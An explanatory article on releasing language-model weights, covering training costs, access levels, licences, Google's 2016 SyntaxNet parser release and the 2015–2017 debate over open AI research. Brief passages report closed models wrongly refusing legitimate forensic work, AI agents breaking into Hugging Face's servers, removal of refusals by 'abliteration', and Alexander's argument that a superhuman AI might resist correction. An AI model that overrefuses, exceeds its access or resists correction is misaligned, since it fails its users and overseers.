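# Releasing language models to the public: what technology companies' open models offer, and the safety trade-offs of releasing weights

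## What is released when a language model is made public

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It learns to do this from examples, and what it learns is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and a modest amount of code can run the model and change it. Most of the companies behind the most capable models keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model through a website or an app, while others publish the weights. Technology companies have published weights since the 2010s, for models ranging from a small program for analysing grammar to systems close to the best in existence. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about the practice, because the same weights can be used by a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside firm and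 by a person who wants a model that will refuse nothing.

### Weights, and who can afford to make them

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a weight that sets its strength. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training by measuring the error in each of the model's guesses and adjusting the weights to make the next guess a little better. *Kimi K3*, the model card for the largest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, so the model fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk.

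Developers begin with pre-training, the expensive stage, in which they feed the model a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), until it has broad knowledge of language and facts. For a leading system, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

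Smaller models cost far less to train. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of a model with 32 billion weights, which the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips over about 56 days, 47 of them for pre-training. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This covers one run of a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models, so a newcomer would pay more. The often-quoted $5.576 million for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is likewise only the number of chip hours multiplied by a market rate.

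Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and continues the training on material chosen for a purpose. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that Apertus, a public Swiss model with 70 billion weights, took about 6 million chip hours to train from scratch. Llama-SEA-LION, a model of the same size that adapts Meta's Llama to South-East Asian languages, took about 76,000, a little over 1% as many, or roughly $150,000 at the rate assumed for Olmo. That was a heavy adaptation, using 200 billion more tokens. Much lighter fine-tuning is also possible, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model, a technique known as distillation. A ministry or university laboratory can afford work on this scale, but only because someone else has already paid for the pre-training.

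Running a model costs little per question, but the cost continues for as long as the model is used, and larger models cost more to run. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to produce each token, but the machine has to hold all of them. Its model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which few people own. Most users of such a model rent it from a hosting company. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 when the weights came out in July 2026, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Smaller models run on much less powerful machines. The K2 Horizon family, which the research institute IFM published in September 2026, ranges from a model for smartwatches to one of 375 billion weights for large companies, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data,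 code* (2026).

### The range of access

Between total secrecy and total publication lie several arrangements. Many rely on an application programming interface (API), a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, of which Olmo 3 fits the last:

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
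|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model in one app or website | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| API | Build the model into other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Weights | Download, run and change the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
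| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | Do the same for any purpose | Olmo 3 |

The biggest step in this range is publishing the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line between closed and open there, because until then the developer can tighten a filter, cancel a customer's access or switch the system off. Many companies offer both closed and open access. Moonshot, for example, keeps all these controls over customers who pay to use Kimi K3 through its API, but has none over people who run the downloaded files.

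### Open-weight and open-source models

People often call almost any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Version 1.0, published in 2024, requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Besides the weights, the developer must publish the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold text that it has no right to share, but must disclose where that text came from and how it was selected and processed.

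OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, listed Olmo and Pythia as models that meet the definition, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as commercial models that do not. Kimi K3 does not meet it either, because some businesses need Moonshot's consent to use it. Moonshot correctly calls it an open-weight model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, using a looser definition of open source as public source code.

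Olmo 3 is a current open-source model whose data, code and intermediate versions can all be downloaded. These extras matter most to researchers. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which rewarding a model at random improved its test scores as much as rewarding correct answers. One explanation is that the test questions were already in the model's training data. Outside researchers can check this with Olmo 3, but not with an open-weight model whose data are secret. They can also trace a piece of Olmo 3's reasoning back to the training documents behind it.

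Even so, an outsider who can read every sentence Olmo learned from cannot reconstruct how some of those sentences were produced. The essay *Open and Shut* (2026) notes that the Olmo team used Alibaba's Qwen to write some of the mathematical training text and drew on reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4, and neither company has disclosed what went into its model.

### What a licence can forbid

Developers use licences to try to keep some control over weights they have released. A licence can restrict who uses the weights, for instance by age, or prohibit certain uses, such as building a competing product (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The K3 licence, which Willison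 quotes, goes further. Companies that sell access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates have a combined revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months.

Moonshot has some chance of enforcing this, because a company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it. Developers have no similar public sign that someone is breaking a ban on fraud or malware, because the offender runs a copy of the model privately. Kapoor and colleagues consider restrictions of this kind hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Researchers can hide identifying patterns in a model's weights to recognise a stray copy later, but Bengio and colleagues describe making the patterns survive changes to the model as an open problem.

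InfoQ (2024) reported that copyright law on weights and training data was still evolving. The Open Source Initiative deliberately left open whether weights need a licence at all or are "free by their nature". If courts decided that weights need no licence, a developer could probably enforce its terms only as a contract, against people who had accepted them, and would have little recourse against someone who got the files from a third party.

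### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Several of the researchers worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But Zhang, whose concern is misuse, adopts the list unchanged.

Broader access lets people examine a model without asking its developer. Scientists can study its inner workings and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, which is impossible with a closed model once its developer has retired that version. Some research also needs a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed. A developer that publishes weights gets free scrutiny from outsiders, but it generally cannot learn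 from users' questions and complaints as it could if it served the model through its own app.

Greater customisability makes a general model useful for a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Outside developers can fine-tune the weights, prune parts of the model or store the numbers less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware. They can also decide what the model may discuss, whereas the maker of a closed model decides this for everyone. Users can therefore remove the refusals that the original developer trained into the model. A common method is called "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". The number of uploads shows that removal is routine, but it is little evidence of how many people use these models or for what.

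Closed models have a milder version of the same weakness, because customers allowed to fine-tune a model through an API can also weaken its refusals. Refusals also sometimes block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to reverse-engineer the attack with closed models. The models misclassified these attempts as an attack in progress and blocked them, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

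A bank or a hospital can fine-tune a model on confidential records and run it on its own machines, without sending any data to the developer. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) also records privacy among the motives of users on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models locally, along with reliability, freedom from imposed restrictions and the chance to experiment. These enthusiasts are hardly typical users, but a firm that builds a product on a model also has reason to want the reliability of a copy that nobody else can alter. The original developer loses business, because it cannot charge for queries that run on someone else's hardware.

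The developer also cannot withdraw access to the weights after release. It can take the files down and ask Hugging Face to do the same, which Bengio and colleagues think would stop many casual wrongdoers, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The operator of a closed model can correct a flaw for all users at once, whereas the publisher of weights can only offer a new version and hope that people install it. Permanent access is an advantage for those who build on the weights, because no change of policy or price can take the model away from them. A company can publish a withheld model later, but it cannot undo a release, so it has to rely on testing beforehand. Zhang cites a warning from the machine-learning professor David Krueger that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe.

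The last property is that the developer cannot monitor use. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It was able to find, ban and report the accounts because every request passed through its own systems. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would not have seen their requests. Specialised hosting companies know which models their customers run, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but this would not cover private machines. Without records of use, neither side of the argument about open weights can say how often people misuse downloaded models.

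### Misuse, competition and control

Specialists use the term "marginal risk" for how much releasing a model's weights adds to the misuse already possible with existing models and other tools. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open weights help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign, and its head, Dario Amodei, responded that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, CBS News reported.

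A release also lets small firms compete by fine-tuning and hosting a model that they could never have pre-trained. Seven companies sold Kimi K3 within days of its release, and none of them had paid for any of its training. Pre-training is still expensive, so all these firms depend on a few developers willing to keep publishing their models.

Once the files are out, a developer can still write a licence, seek help from hosting companies and offer a corrected version. It has the most control before publication, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to release the weights at all.

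## SyntaxNet and Parsey McParseface, 2016: a parser released with its weights

On 12 May 2016 Google released SyntaxNet, its code for building and training parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. It also released the weights of an English parser that its researchers had already trained. They called it Parsey McParseface, which iTnews explained in *Google open sources Parsey McParseface language tool* was a joke on the online campaign to name a British polar research ship Boaty McBoatface. Parsey analyses sentences and cannot write them, so it is much more limited than Kimi K3 or Olmo, but Google released it on terms that would suit a modern open-weight model.

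### Links between words

A dependency parser attaches each word in a sentence to another word, its head, and labels the link. Petrov (2016), in *Announcing SyntaxNet*, Google's account of the release, begins with the example "Alice saw Bob". The verb "saw" is the root of the sentence, "Alice" is its subject, and "Bob" is its direct object. Other software can use these links to work out who saw Bob or whom Alice saw, even when the sentence also mentions what Alice had been reading and that she saw Bob yesterday. Petrov hoped that developers would use Parsey McParseface for translation and for extracting information from text.

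Parsing is hard because grammar alone usually permits several structures. In Petrov's example, "Alice drove down the street in her car", the phrase "in her car" can depend on "drove", which puts Alice in the car, or on "street", which puts the street in the car. People reject the second reading without noticing it because they know that streets don't fit inside cars. Petrov writes that these ambiguities multiply, so a sentence of 20 or 30 words commonly has hundreds of possible structures and may have tens of thousands. The parser has to find the sensible structure when almost all of the others are nonsense.

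### Six decisions for three words

SyntaxNet builds the structure step by step while moving through the sentence from left to right. It keeps a stack, which holds the words it is still working on, and a buffer, which holds the words it has not yet reached. Three kinds of decision are available:

- A shift moves the next word from the buffer to the top of the stack.
- A left arc makes the second word on the stack depend on the top word, and removes the second word.
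- A right arc makes the top word depend on the word beneath it, and removes the top word.

The stack starts with an artificial word, ROOT, to which the main verb attaches at the end. "Alice saw Bob" then takes six decisions:

| Decision | Stack afterwards | Buffer afterwards | New link |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | ROOT | Alice, saw, Bob | |
| 1. Shift | ROOT, Alice | saw, Bob | |
| 2. Shift | ROOT, Alice, saw | Bob | |
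| 3. Left arc | ROOT, saw | Bob | "Alice" is the subject of "saw" |
| 4. Shift | ROOT, saw, Bob | (empty) | |
| 5. Right arc | ROOT, saw | (empty) | "Bob" is the object of "saw" |
| 6. Right arc | ROOT | (empty) | "saw" is the root |

Each word enters the stack once and leaves it once, so a sentence of *m* words always takes 2*m* decisions, as Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016) note in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, the paper behind SyntaxNet.

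In the sentence about the car, the parser chooses between the two readings when "street" is on top of the stack and "in" is next in the buffer. If it makes a right arc, "street" leaves the stack and "in her car" can no longer depend on it, which leads toward the sensible reading. If it shifts "in" instead, "street" stays on the stack and the phrase will end up attached to it. The word "car", which shows a human reader which structure is right, is still two places further along in the buffer.

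A neural network gives each permitted decision a score. Its input is the words near the top of the stack and the front of the buffer, their likely parts of speech, and the links already made around them. The network turns each of these into a list of numbers and passes the lists through two layers of 1,024 units to produce the scores. It learns from sentences that linguists have analysed by hand, which show the correct decision at each step.

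SyntaxNet uses the scores in a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial parses, extends each by every permitted decision, and retains only the best results. The simplest method, greedy parsing, takes the best decision at each step and never goes back, whereas beam search can keep a structure that scores second best at "in" until the parser reaches "car". For English, Andor and colleagues kept 32 partial parses in their research model and eight in Parsey, which they tuned for a balance of speed, simplicity and accuracy.

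### Label bias

A surviving parse is of little use if later words cannot raise it above its rivals. Whether they can depends on how the program turns scores into probabilities, and this is the main subject of the paper by Andor and colleagues. Let *ρ* be the score that the network gives to a decision *d* after all the decisions before it. Under local normalisation, the program converts scores into probabilities at every step and multiplies the results:

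$$p_L(d_1,\dots,d_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\exp \rho(d_1,\dots,d_{j-1},d_j)}{Z_L(d_1,\dots,d_{j-1})}$$

Here *Z_L* is the sum of exp *ρ* over all the decisions permitted at that step, so the probabilities at each step add up to 1. Under global normalisation, the program adds up the raw scores along the whole sequence and converts them only once:

$$p_G(d_1,\dots,d_n)=\frac{\exp \sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho(d_1,\dots,d_{j-1},d_j)}{Z_G}$$

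*Z_G* is the sum of the same exponential over every possible complete sequence of decisions for the sentence.

The local formula has a defect called label bias. Suppose a partial parse contains a mistake and has 40% of the probability. The probabilities of its possible continuations always add up to that 40%, however badly the next words fit. Later words can change how the 40% is divided among the continuations but cannot reduce it.

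Andor and colleagues show this with a toy problem that has only two sentences. The program must label "a b c" with the tags A B C, and "a b e" with the tags A D E, using only the symbols it has read so far. When it reaches b, it cannot determine whether the tag should be B or D. If it gives B 60% and D 40%, it can give the correct answer at most 60% for the first sentence and 40% for the second. No other split fixes this, because the two figures cannot add up to more than 100%. The arrival of c should rule out D, but the local model cannot go back and change the probabilities it assigned at b.

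A global model solves the problem with a single number, *α*. It adds *α* to a tag sequence's score for each pair of neighbouring tags that occurs in the data, and for each pairing of a symbol with a tag that occurs there. For "a b c", the tags A B C score 5*α*, and no other sequence scores more than 4*α*. As *α* grows, the probability of A B C approaches 1, as does that of A D E for "a b e". When *α* is 5, both probabilities are above 98%.

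Letting the local model look one symbol ahead also solves the toy problem, since it can then see the c or the e before tagging b. But one symbol is not enough for the longer pair "a b b c" and "a b b e", and with enough repetitions of b, any fixed lookahead fails. A global model can represent everything that a local one can, and more. Andor and colleagues credit this theorem to Smith and Johnson in 2007.

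The global formula takes more computation. A sentence has too many possible parses to compute *Z_G* exactly, so during training the researchers summed only over the parses in the beam. Whenever the correct parse fell out of the beam, they stopped there, adjusted the weights and moved on. They also found it much faster to train with the local formula first and finish with the global one.

To find out how much label bias matters with real sentences, the researchers trained parsers that could not see any word beyond the current one. A greedy parser attached 76.96% of words to the right head. Adding a beam to a locally normalised parser raised this to 81.35%, while a globally normalised parser reached 93.60%. With normal lookahead restored, the local parser with a beam got 93.07% and the global one 94.01%. In ordinary use, global normalisation improved accuracy by only about one percentage point,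 because lookahead already made up for most of the label bias. The larger gap without lookahead would matter for software that has to parse speech or typing word by word as it arrives.

Label bias could also cause errors in models the researchers trained to shorten news sentences by keeping or dropping each word. For one sentence about Pervez Musharraf's appearance in court, the local model gave a probability of 0.16 to deleting every word and 0.13 to a sensible summary, so the more thorough search returned nothing. The global model gave the empty summary a probability below 0.0001.

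### "The most accurate such model in the world"

Petrov made that claim about Parsey itself. Andor and colleagues tested Parsey alongside their larger research model and several older systems, including a parser that Google researchers had described in 2015. The figures below are the percentage of words attached to the right head:

| Parser | Wall Street Journal | Other news | Web text | Questions |
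|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's parser of 2015 | 94.23 | 94.10 | 89.55 | 94.74 |
| SyntaxNet research model | 94.61 | 94.44 | 90.17 | 95.40 |
| Parsey McParseface | not given | 94.15 | 89.08 | 94.77 |

The research model beat every other system in the comparison on all four kinds of English text, so Google had good reason to call it the best published parser. The case for Parsey is much weaker, because it beat Google's earlier parser by only 0.05 points on news and 0.03 on questions, and scored almost half a point lower on web text.

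Petrov's figure for web text does not match the paper either. He wrote that Parsey achieved just over 90%, which fits the research model's 90.17% but not Parsey's 89.08%. The difference is small, and he may have taken the number from the wrong row. iTnews, InformationWeek's *Google Sets 'Parsey McParseface' Free* and Darrow's (2016) Fortune report, *Google Releases New Tools to Help Computers Learn English*, all repeated his figure.

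Google estimated that trained linguists agree with one another on 96 to 97% of links. Petrov based this figure on the company's own annotation projects because he knew of no published study of human performance, and he concluded that Parsey was approaching human accuracy, but only on well-formed text. A 20-word sentence still contains a little over one wrong link on average at 94% accuracy, and more than two at 89%. Petrov named attachment ambiguities like the phrase about the car as the major source of the remaining errors, since resolving them takes knowledge of the world that the parser did not have.

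The day after the release, Explosion, the company behind the competing language software spaCy, published an assessment titled *SyntaxNet in context*. Explosion described Parsey as "only inches ahead" of recent academic work that used a more complicated network with less tuning. It put Parsey's speed at about 600 words a second and spaCy's at about 15,000, and reported 92.4% accuracy for spaCy on the same benchmark. At those speeds, a billion words would take Parsey more than 19 days and spaCy less than 19 hours.

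Explosion had an interest in the comparison, but it gave Parsey credit. It argued that the extra accuracy was probably significant in practice, because about 80% of the links in a text are so easy that getting them right adds little. If both programs made all their mistakes on the remaining 20%, Parsey would get about 71% of the hard links right and spaCy 62%. Explosion also thought other researchers might never have done Google's patient work of testing and refining a known design, because novel ideas make researchers look cleverer. It pointed out that developers could download Parsey, while comparable academic parsers existed only in papers.

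Google's lead in accuracy was brief. The online results table *dependency parsing* lists a parser by Dozat and Manning (2017) at 95.66% on the Wall Street Journal text, a point above Google's research model. The two scores are not quite comparable because the teams used different versions of the conversion software to prepare the test sentences.

### What developers and researchers gained

The release contained the trained English model and all the code needed to train new ones. Google chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including competitors, use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. The licence has no list of forbidden uses and no revenue threshold like the one in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3. Explosion immediately announced that it wanted to connect Parsey to spaCy.

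The training code mattered because text varies. Explosion gave the example of capital letters, which are strong evidence of a name in a financial report but almost meaningless in a tweet. A company that wanted to analyse tweets could train its own SyntaxNet parser on them if it had enough sentences with the correct links marked. Petrov directed people without such data to Universal Dependencies, an international project, supported by Google, that publishes treebanks, which are collections of sentences analysed by hand, in many languages under one set of rules.

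Three months after the release, *Meet Parsey's Cousins* (Alberti, Orr and Petrov, 2016) reported that researchers were having trouble training first-rate SyntaxNet models for other languages. Training a network requires choosing settings, such as how fast the weights change and which random numbers they start from, and nobody had a reliable method for choosing them. Google tried many combinations at once, training more than 70 models per language on average, and released only the best. Each model could take several days to train on very fast hardware. The tuning raised accuracy by as much as four percentage points. If each run took three days, a university group with a single fast machine would need about seven months to train that many models for one language.

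The result was Parsey's Cousins, a set of finished models for 40 languages, which by Google's count were the native languages of more than half the world's population. The team also had to extend SyntaxNet to detect where words begin and end in Chinese, which does not put spaces between them, and to analyse word endings, which in Russian can show whether a word is the subject or the object.

The case for releasing weights is clearer with the Cousins than with Parsey. Google had already published the code in May, and the treebanks were available to everyone, but these had not been enough for outsiders to match Google's results. Publishing the weights gave them the benefit of some 2,800 training runs that few of them could have afforded.

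### Google's interests

Google said it released the software to share its research and to help developers and researchers, and, with the Cousins, to further work on the world's languages. It did not present the release as a commercial move, but its posts show two connections with its business. SyntaxNet ran on TensorFlow, the machine-learning software that Google had made public in November 2015, and Petrov described the SyntaxNet models as among the most complex networks the company had trained with it. By August 2016, Parsey was, in the words of Alberti and colleagues, "the basis for the Cloud Natural Language API", Google's hosted service for analysing text.

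So Google was offering a service based on the same model it gave away. Moonshot would do much the same with Kimi K3 ten years later. Firms with engineers and computers could run Parsey themselves, while others could use Google's service. Google might have lost some customers to the free version, but releasing it also made developers familiar with the technology.

InformationWeek was more explicit about the commercial connection. It grouped SyntaxNet with releases by Baidu, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and suggested that these companies wanted outside attention to improve tools they used in-house. It added that AI tools might bring revenue to Google and other cloud providers, since much of this software was designed to run in the cloud. As context for the release, Darrow reported that Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Facebook were spending large sums on language tools. These commercial explanations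 are reasonable inferences from how the companies made money, but neither article quotes anyone at Google confirming them.

Google may also have released the parser to help it recruit good researchers, who like to publish and may be easier to hire if they can release their work. But Petrov did not mention hiring, and neither did iTnews, InformationWeek or Darrow, so there is much less evidence for this motive than for Google's interest in TensorFlow and cloud services.

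### ParseySaurus, the 2017 contest and the archive

In March 2017 Google released a major upgrade, which Weiss and Petrov (2017) described in *An Upgrade to SyntaxNet, New Models and a Parsing Competition*. The older parsers treated each word as a unit, so they had to rely mostly on context for words that had not occurred in training. The new models, called ParseySaurus, read each word character by character and could use its spelling. Weiss and Petrov illustrated the idea with an old nonsense sentence about a "gostak" that "distims" the "doshes". An English speaker can tell that "doshes" is a plural noun without knowing what a dosh is. This ability is more useful in Russian, Turkish or Hungarian, where one word can have dozens of forms, many of which never appear in the training text.

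*SyntaxNet Models for the CoNLL 2017 Shared Task* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2017) compares the new models with Parsey's Cousins on 52 treebanks. It uses a stricter measure, which counts a word as correct only if both its head and the label on the link are right. The new models averaged 79.33%, up from 75.85% for Parsey's Cousins. The score for Latvian rose by almost 12 points, while the score on the main Czech treebank fell by about one point.

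Google timed the release of ParseySaurus for a contest at the 2017 Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), which it helped to organise with Charles University in Prague and others. It published models for all 64 training treebanks to give even small teams a strong starting point, and added a tutorial on training models. The tutorial used Google's cloud platform, so it also introduced small teams to a product that Google sold.

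*CoNLL 2017 Shared Task* (Zeman, Popel and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of 32 systems on 81 test sets in 49 languages. Contestants had to start from raw text, as a real application would. Stanford University's team won with 76.30%, ahead of Cornell's with 75.00%. In *Results*, his message to the participants, Zeman (2017) recalled that Stanford had joined late on a Friday night, let its system run for sixteen hours and taken first place. The winning parser also built up words from characters, and according to *Proceedings of the CoNLL 2017 Shared Task* (Hajič and Zeman, 2017), it came first on all five relevant measures. It ran the test on four processors with 16 gigabytes of memory, a quarter of what each of the next two teams used.

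Google's ParseySaurus models have no official score, so Stanford's win does not show how far they had fallen behind. The organisers had added four surprise languages, including North Sámi and Upper Sorbian, for which Google had prepared no models, so Zeman and colleagues left SyntaxNet out of the ranking. Google published scores for the other languages, but measured them on text that people had already divided correctly into words and sentences. Universal Dependencies' *Baseline results* warns that such scores are unrealistic for a contest that began with raw text.

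A smaller program from Charles University, UDPipe, became the contest's working baseline. It handled every stage from raw text to finished parse and placed thirteenth with 68.35%, ahead of 20 of the 32 entries. About half the teams adopted its division of the text into words and sentences. Google's models were probably more accurate at parsing itself, but a program that handled every stage was more useful to contestants.

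Some developers outside the contest reached a similar view, including the group askplatypus, which had built a small web service that let other programs send sentences to SyntaxNet. The group later marked the project, *SyntaxNet API*, as obsolete and recommended spaCy and Stanford's software as much easier to use, with similar performance and much better division of text into words. From 2018, BERT and its successors removed the need for a separate parser in many products. In 2020 Google archived research models that it no longer maintained, removing them from the main branch of its TensorFlow models repository, and SyntaxNet's folder is no longer in that branch. Anyone who still uses a copy has to fix any problems without Google's help.

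### What a parser could do in the wrong hands

The most obvious misuse of a parser is to analyse other people's writing on a large scale, though it cannot explain how to make a weapon or write a fraudulent email. A search for a name finds every message containing it, whereas a program that has the grammatical links can pick out the messages in which that person met, paid or criticised someone. A secret police force might ask Petrov's harmless questions, about whom Alice saw and when, about people named in millions of intercepted letters.

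Small organisations could already parse text at the necessary scale. Explosion says it had parsed every comment posted to the discussion site Reddit in 2015 to map how people used words and phrases. For the CoNLL contest, Zeman and colleagues used UDPipe to parse about 90 billion words of web text in 45 languages. At 600 words a second, one copy of Parsey would take almost five years to parse that much text. Anyone with enough machines could run 300 copies and finish in under a week, without Google being able to see what they were doing.

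Releasing Parsey probably added little risk in English. A government that wanted to monitor messages could already use spaCy, which was 25 times faster and almost as accurate, and Parsey was weakest on the informal writing that such a government would most want to read. The Cousins may have added more risk, because good parsers were scarcer in other languages, but their quality varied widely. In tests by Alberti, Andor and colleagues, the Persian model got about 80% of heads and labels right and the Kazakh model only 44%. Zeman and colleagues consider anything below 50% hardly useful for further processing.

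Petrov's announcement does not discuss misuse, and neither do the articles by iTnews, InformationWeek, Darrow and Explosion. The closest any of them comes is a link in InformationWeek's report to another article, headed "Artificial Intelligence: Don't Fear It, Embrace It". These five texts, all from the first days after the release, suggest that misuse was not a prominent part of the public discussion of SyntaxNet, though some people may still have been worried about it.

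## The argument of 2015 to 2017 over whether AI research should be open

Five months before Google released SyntaxNet, a group of researchers and technology investors founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, and promised to share its work. They were thinking of systems far more capable than a parser, ones that might one day match people at almost any intellectual task. Critics replied that publishing the plans for such a system could be very dangerous. Nobody had such a system to test, so both sides relied on analogies, economics and, in one case, a small mathematical model.

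### OpenAI's founding pledge

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December and said its backers had committed $1 billion. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders reasoned that a laboratory with no investors to repay could put the public first. They wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed as possible.

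The pledge encouraged researchers to publish but did not oblige them to, and the statement did not mention trained weights. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the press release on the same day with the wording "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Six days later the blogger Scott Alexander published a reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). It quotes an interview in which OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their strategy. Altman expected OpenAI's software to surpass human intelligence and said everyone would be able to use it. The interviewer, Steven Levy, asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, so their many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single dominant system that went wrong or fell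 into the wrong hands.

Alexander thought this missed the main danger, that a superhuman AI might not obey anyone. He replaced Dr. Evil with two developers. Dr. Good tests her system until she is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral skips the tests because he only wants to finish first. That makes him faster, so the hope is that the best researchers will refuse to work with him. But if Dr. Good publishes her findings before she has finished testing, he can download her work and switch it on without their help.

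The story depends on two assumptions. Alexander feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal-level to far beyond human ability in as little as a month. He noted that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also assumed that such an AI would be hard to control, since programs follow the code their makers wrote, even when it isn't what the makers meant, and one cleverer than its makers might resist correction. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made much more sense if AI advanced slowly and stayed controllable. Language models have since improved over years, through many intermediate versions, which is closer to his slow case, though a faster stage could still come.

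Alexander worried much less about monopoly. Microsoft once seemed unbeatable, but Apple and Google overtook it, and governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too powerful. He thought even a world run by Google would be far better than human extinction. That comparison decides the question against openness only if openness makes extinction considerably more likely, and he did not estimate how much more likely. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he gives more importance to ownership, because an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. He weighs this against the risk that no gatekeeper could stop criminals from using it.

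### Bostrom's kinds of openness

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the most detailed analysis of the question, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, first as a technical report (Bostrom, 2016) and then as a journal article in 2017. The paper treats openness as several separate choices, because a laboratory can, for example, publish its safety methods while keeping its code secret.

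| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, but may later bring rivals too close to the leader |
| Data | Similar to code, with the added problem of users' privacy |
| Safety techniques | Good, provided that little else leaks out with them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: helps society prepare, but may intensify a race |
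| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust between rivals |

Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term. One person can use an algorithm without leaving less for others, so sharing it benefits more people at little cost. But he took seriously the objection, in the tradition of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that firms invest in research partly because they hope for a period of monopoly, so a rule that made every developer share might reduce investment. He could not tell whether such a rule would speed up or slow down progress overall. He thought a single laboratory's voluntary decision to share would probably speed it up.

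Firms also have selfish reasons to share. They can profit when free software makes something else they own more valuable, as Google could with the cloud service it based on Parsey. Openness helps them recruit, because researchers build their reputations by publishing.

His long-term worry was about the last stage before someone builds an AI far more capable than people. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose the final safety work takes six months and can start only when the rest of the system is complete. A developer with a two-year lead can finish the work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead must skip it or let a less careful rival overtake. The leader faces the same choice if the safe version of its system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more developers near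 the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom did not list trained weights as a separate kind of openness. Releasing weights equalises what people can use more than what they can build, because a rival that wants to build a better model must still pay for its own pre-training.

### Spreading control

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that a closer race would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. He used an example to show how secrecy favours large groups. Suppose a powerful AI requires five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each of them within ten years. She has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five, while a team of ten such researchers has a chance of about 12%. If four of the ideas are already public, her chance rises to 10% and the team's to 65%. Openness therefore helps small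 groups most. But Bostrom noted that if the last idea immediately made its finder dominant, openness would have made it easier for a small group to take control of everyone else's future.

He doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, as Altman hoped, because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and nothing guarantees that any of them will act in people's interests. He also feared a world with too many independent powers. If it became cheap to engineer a destructive microbe but remained expensive to defend against one, the chance of somebody releasing it would grow with the number of people able to make it.

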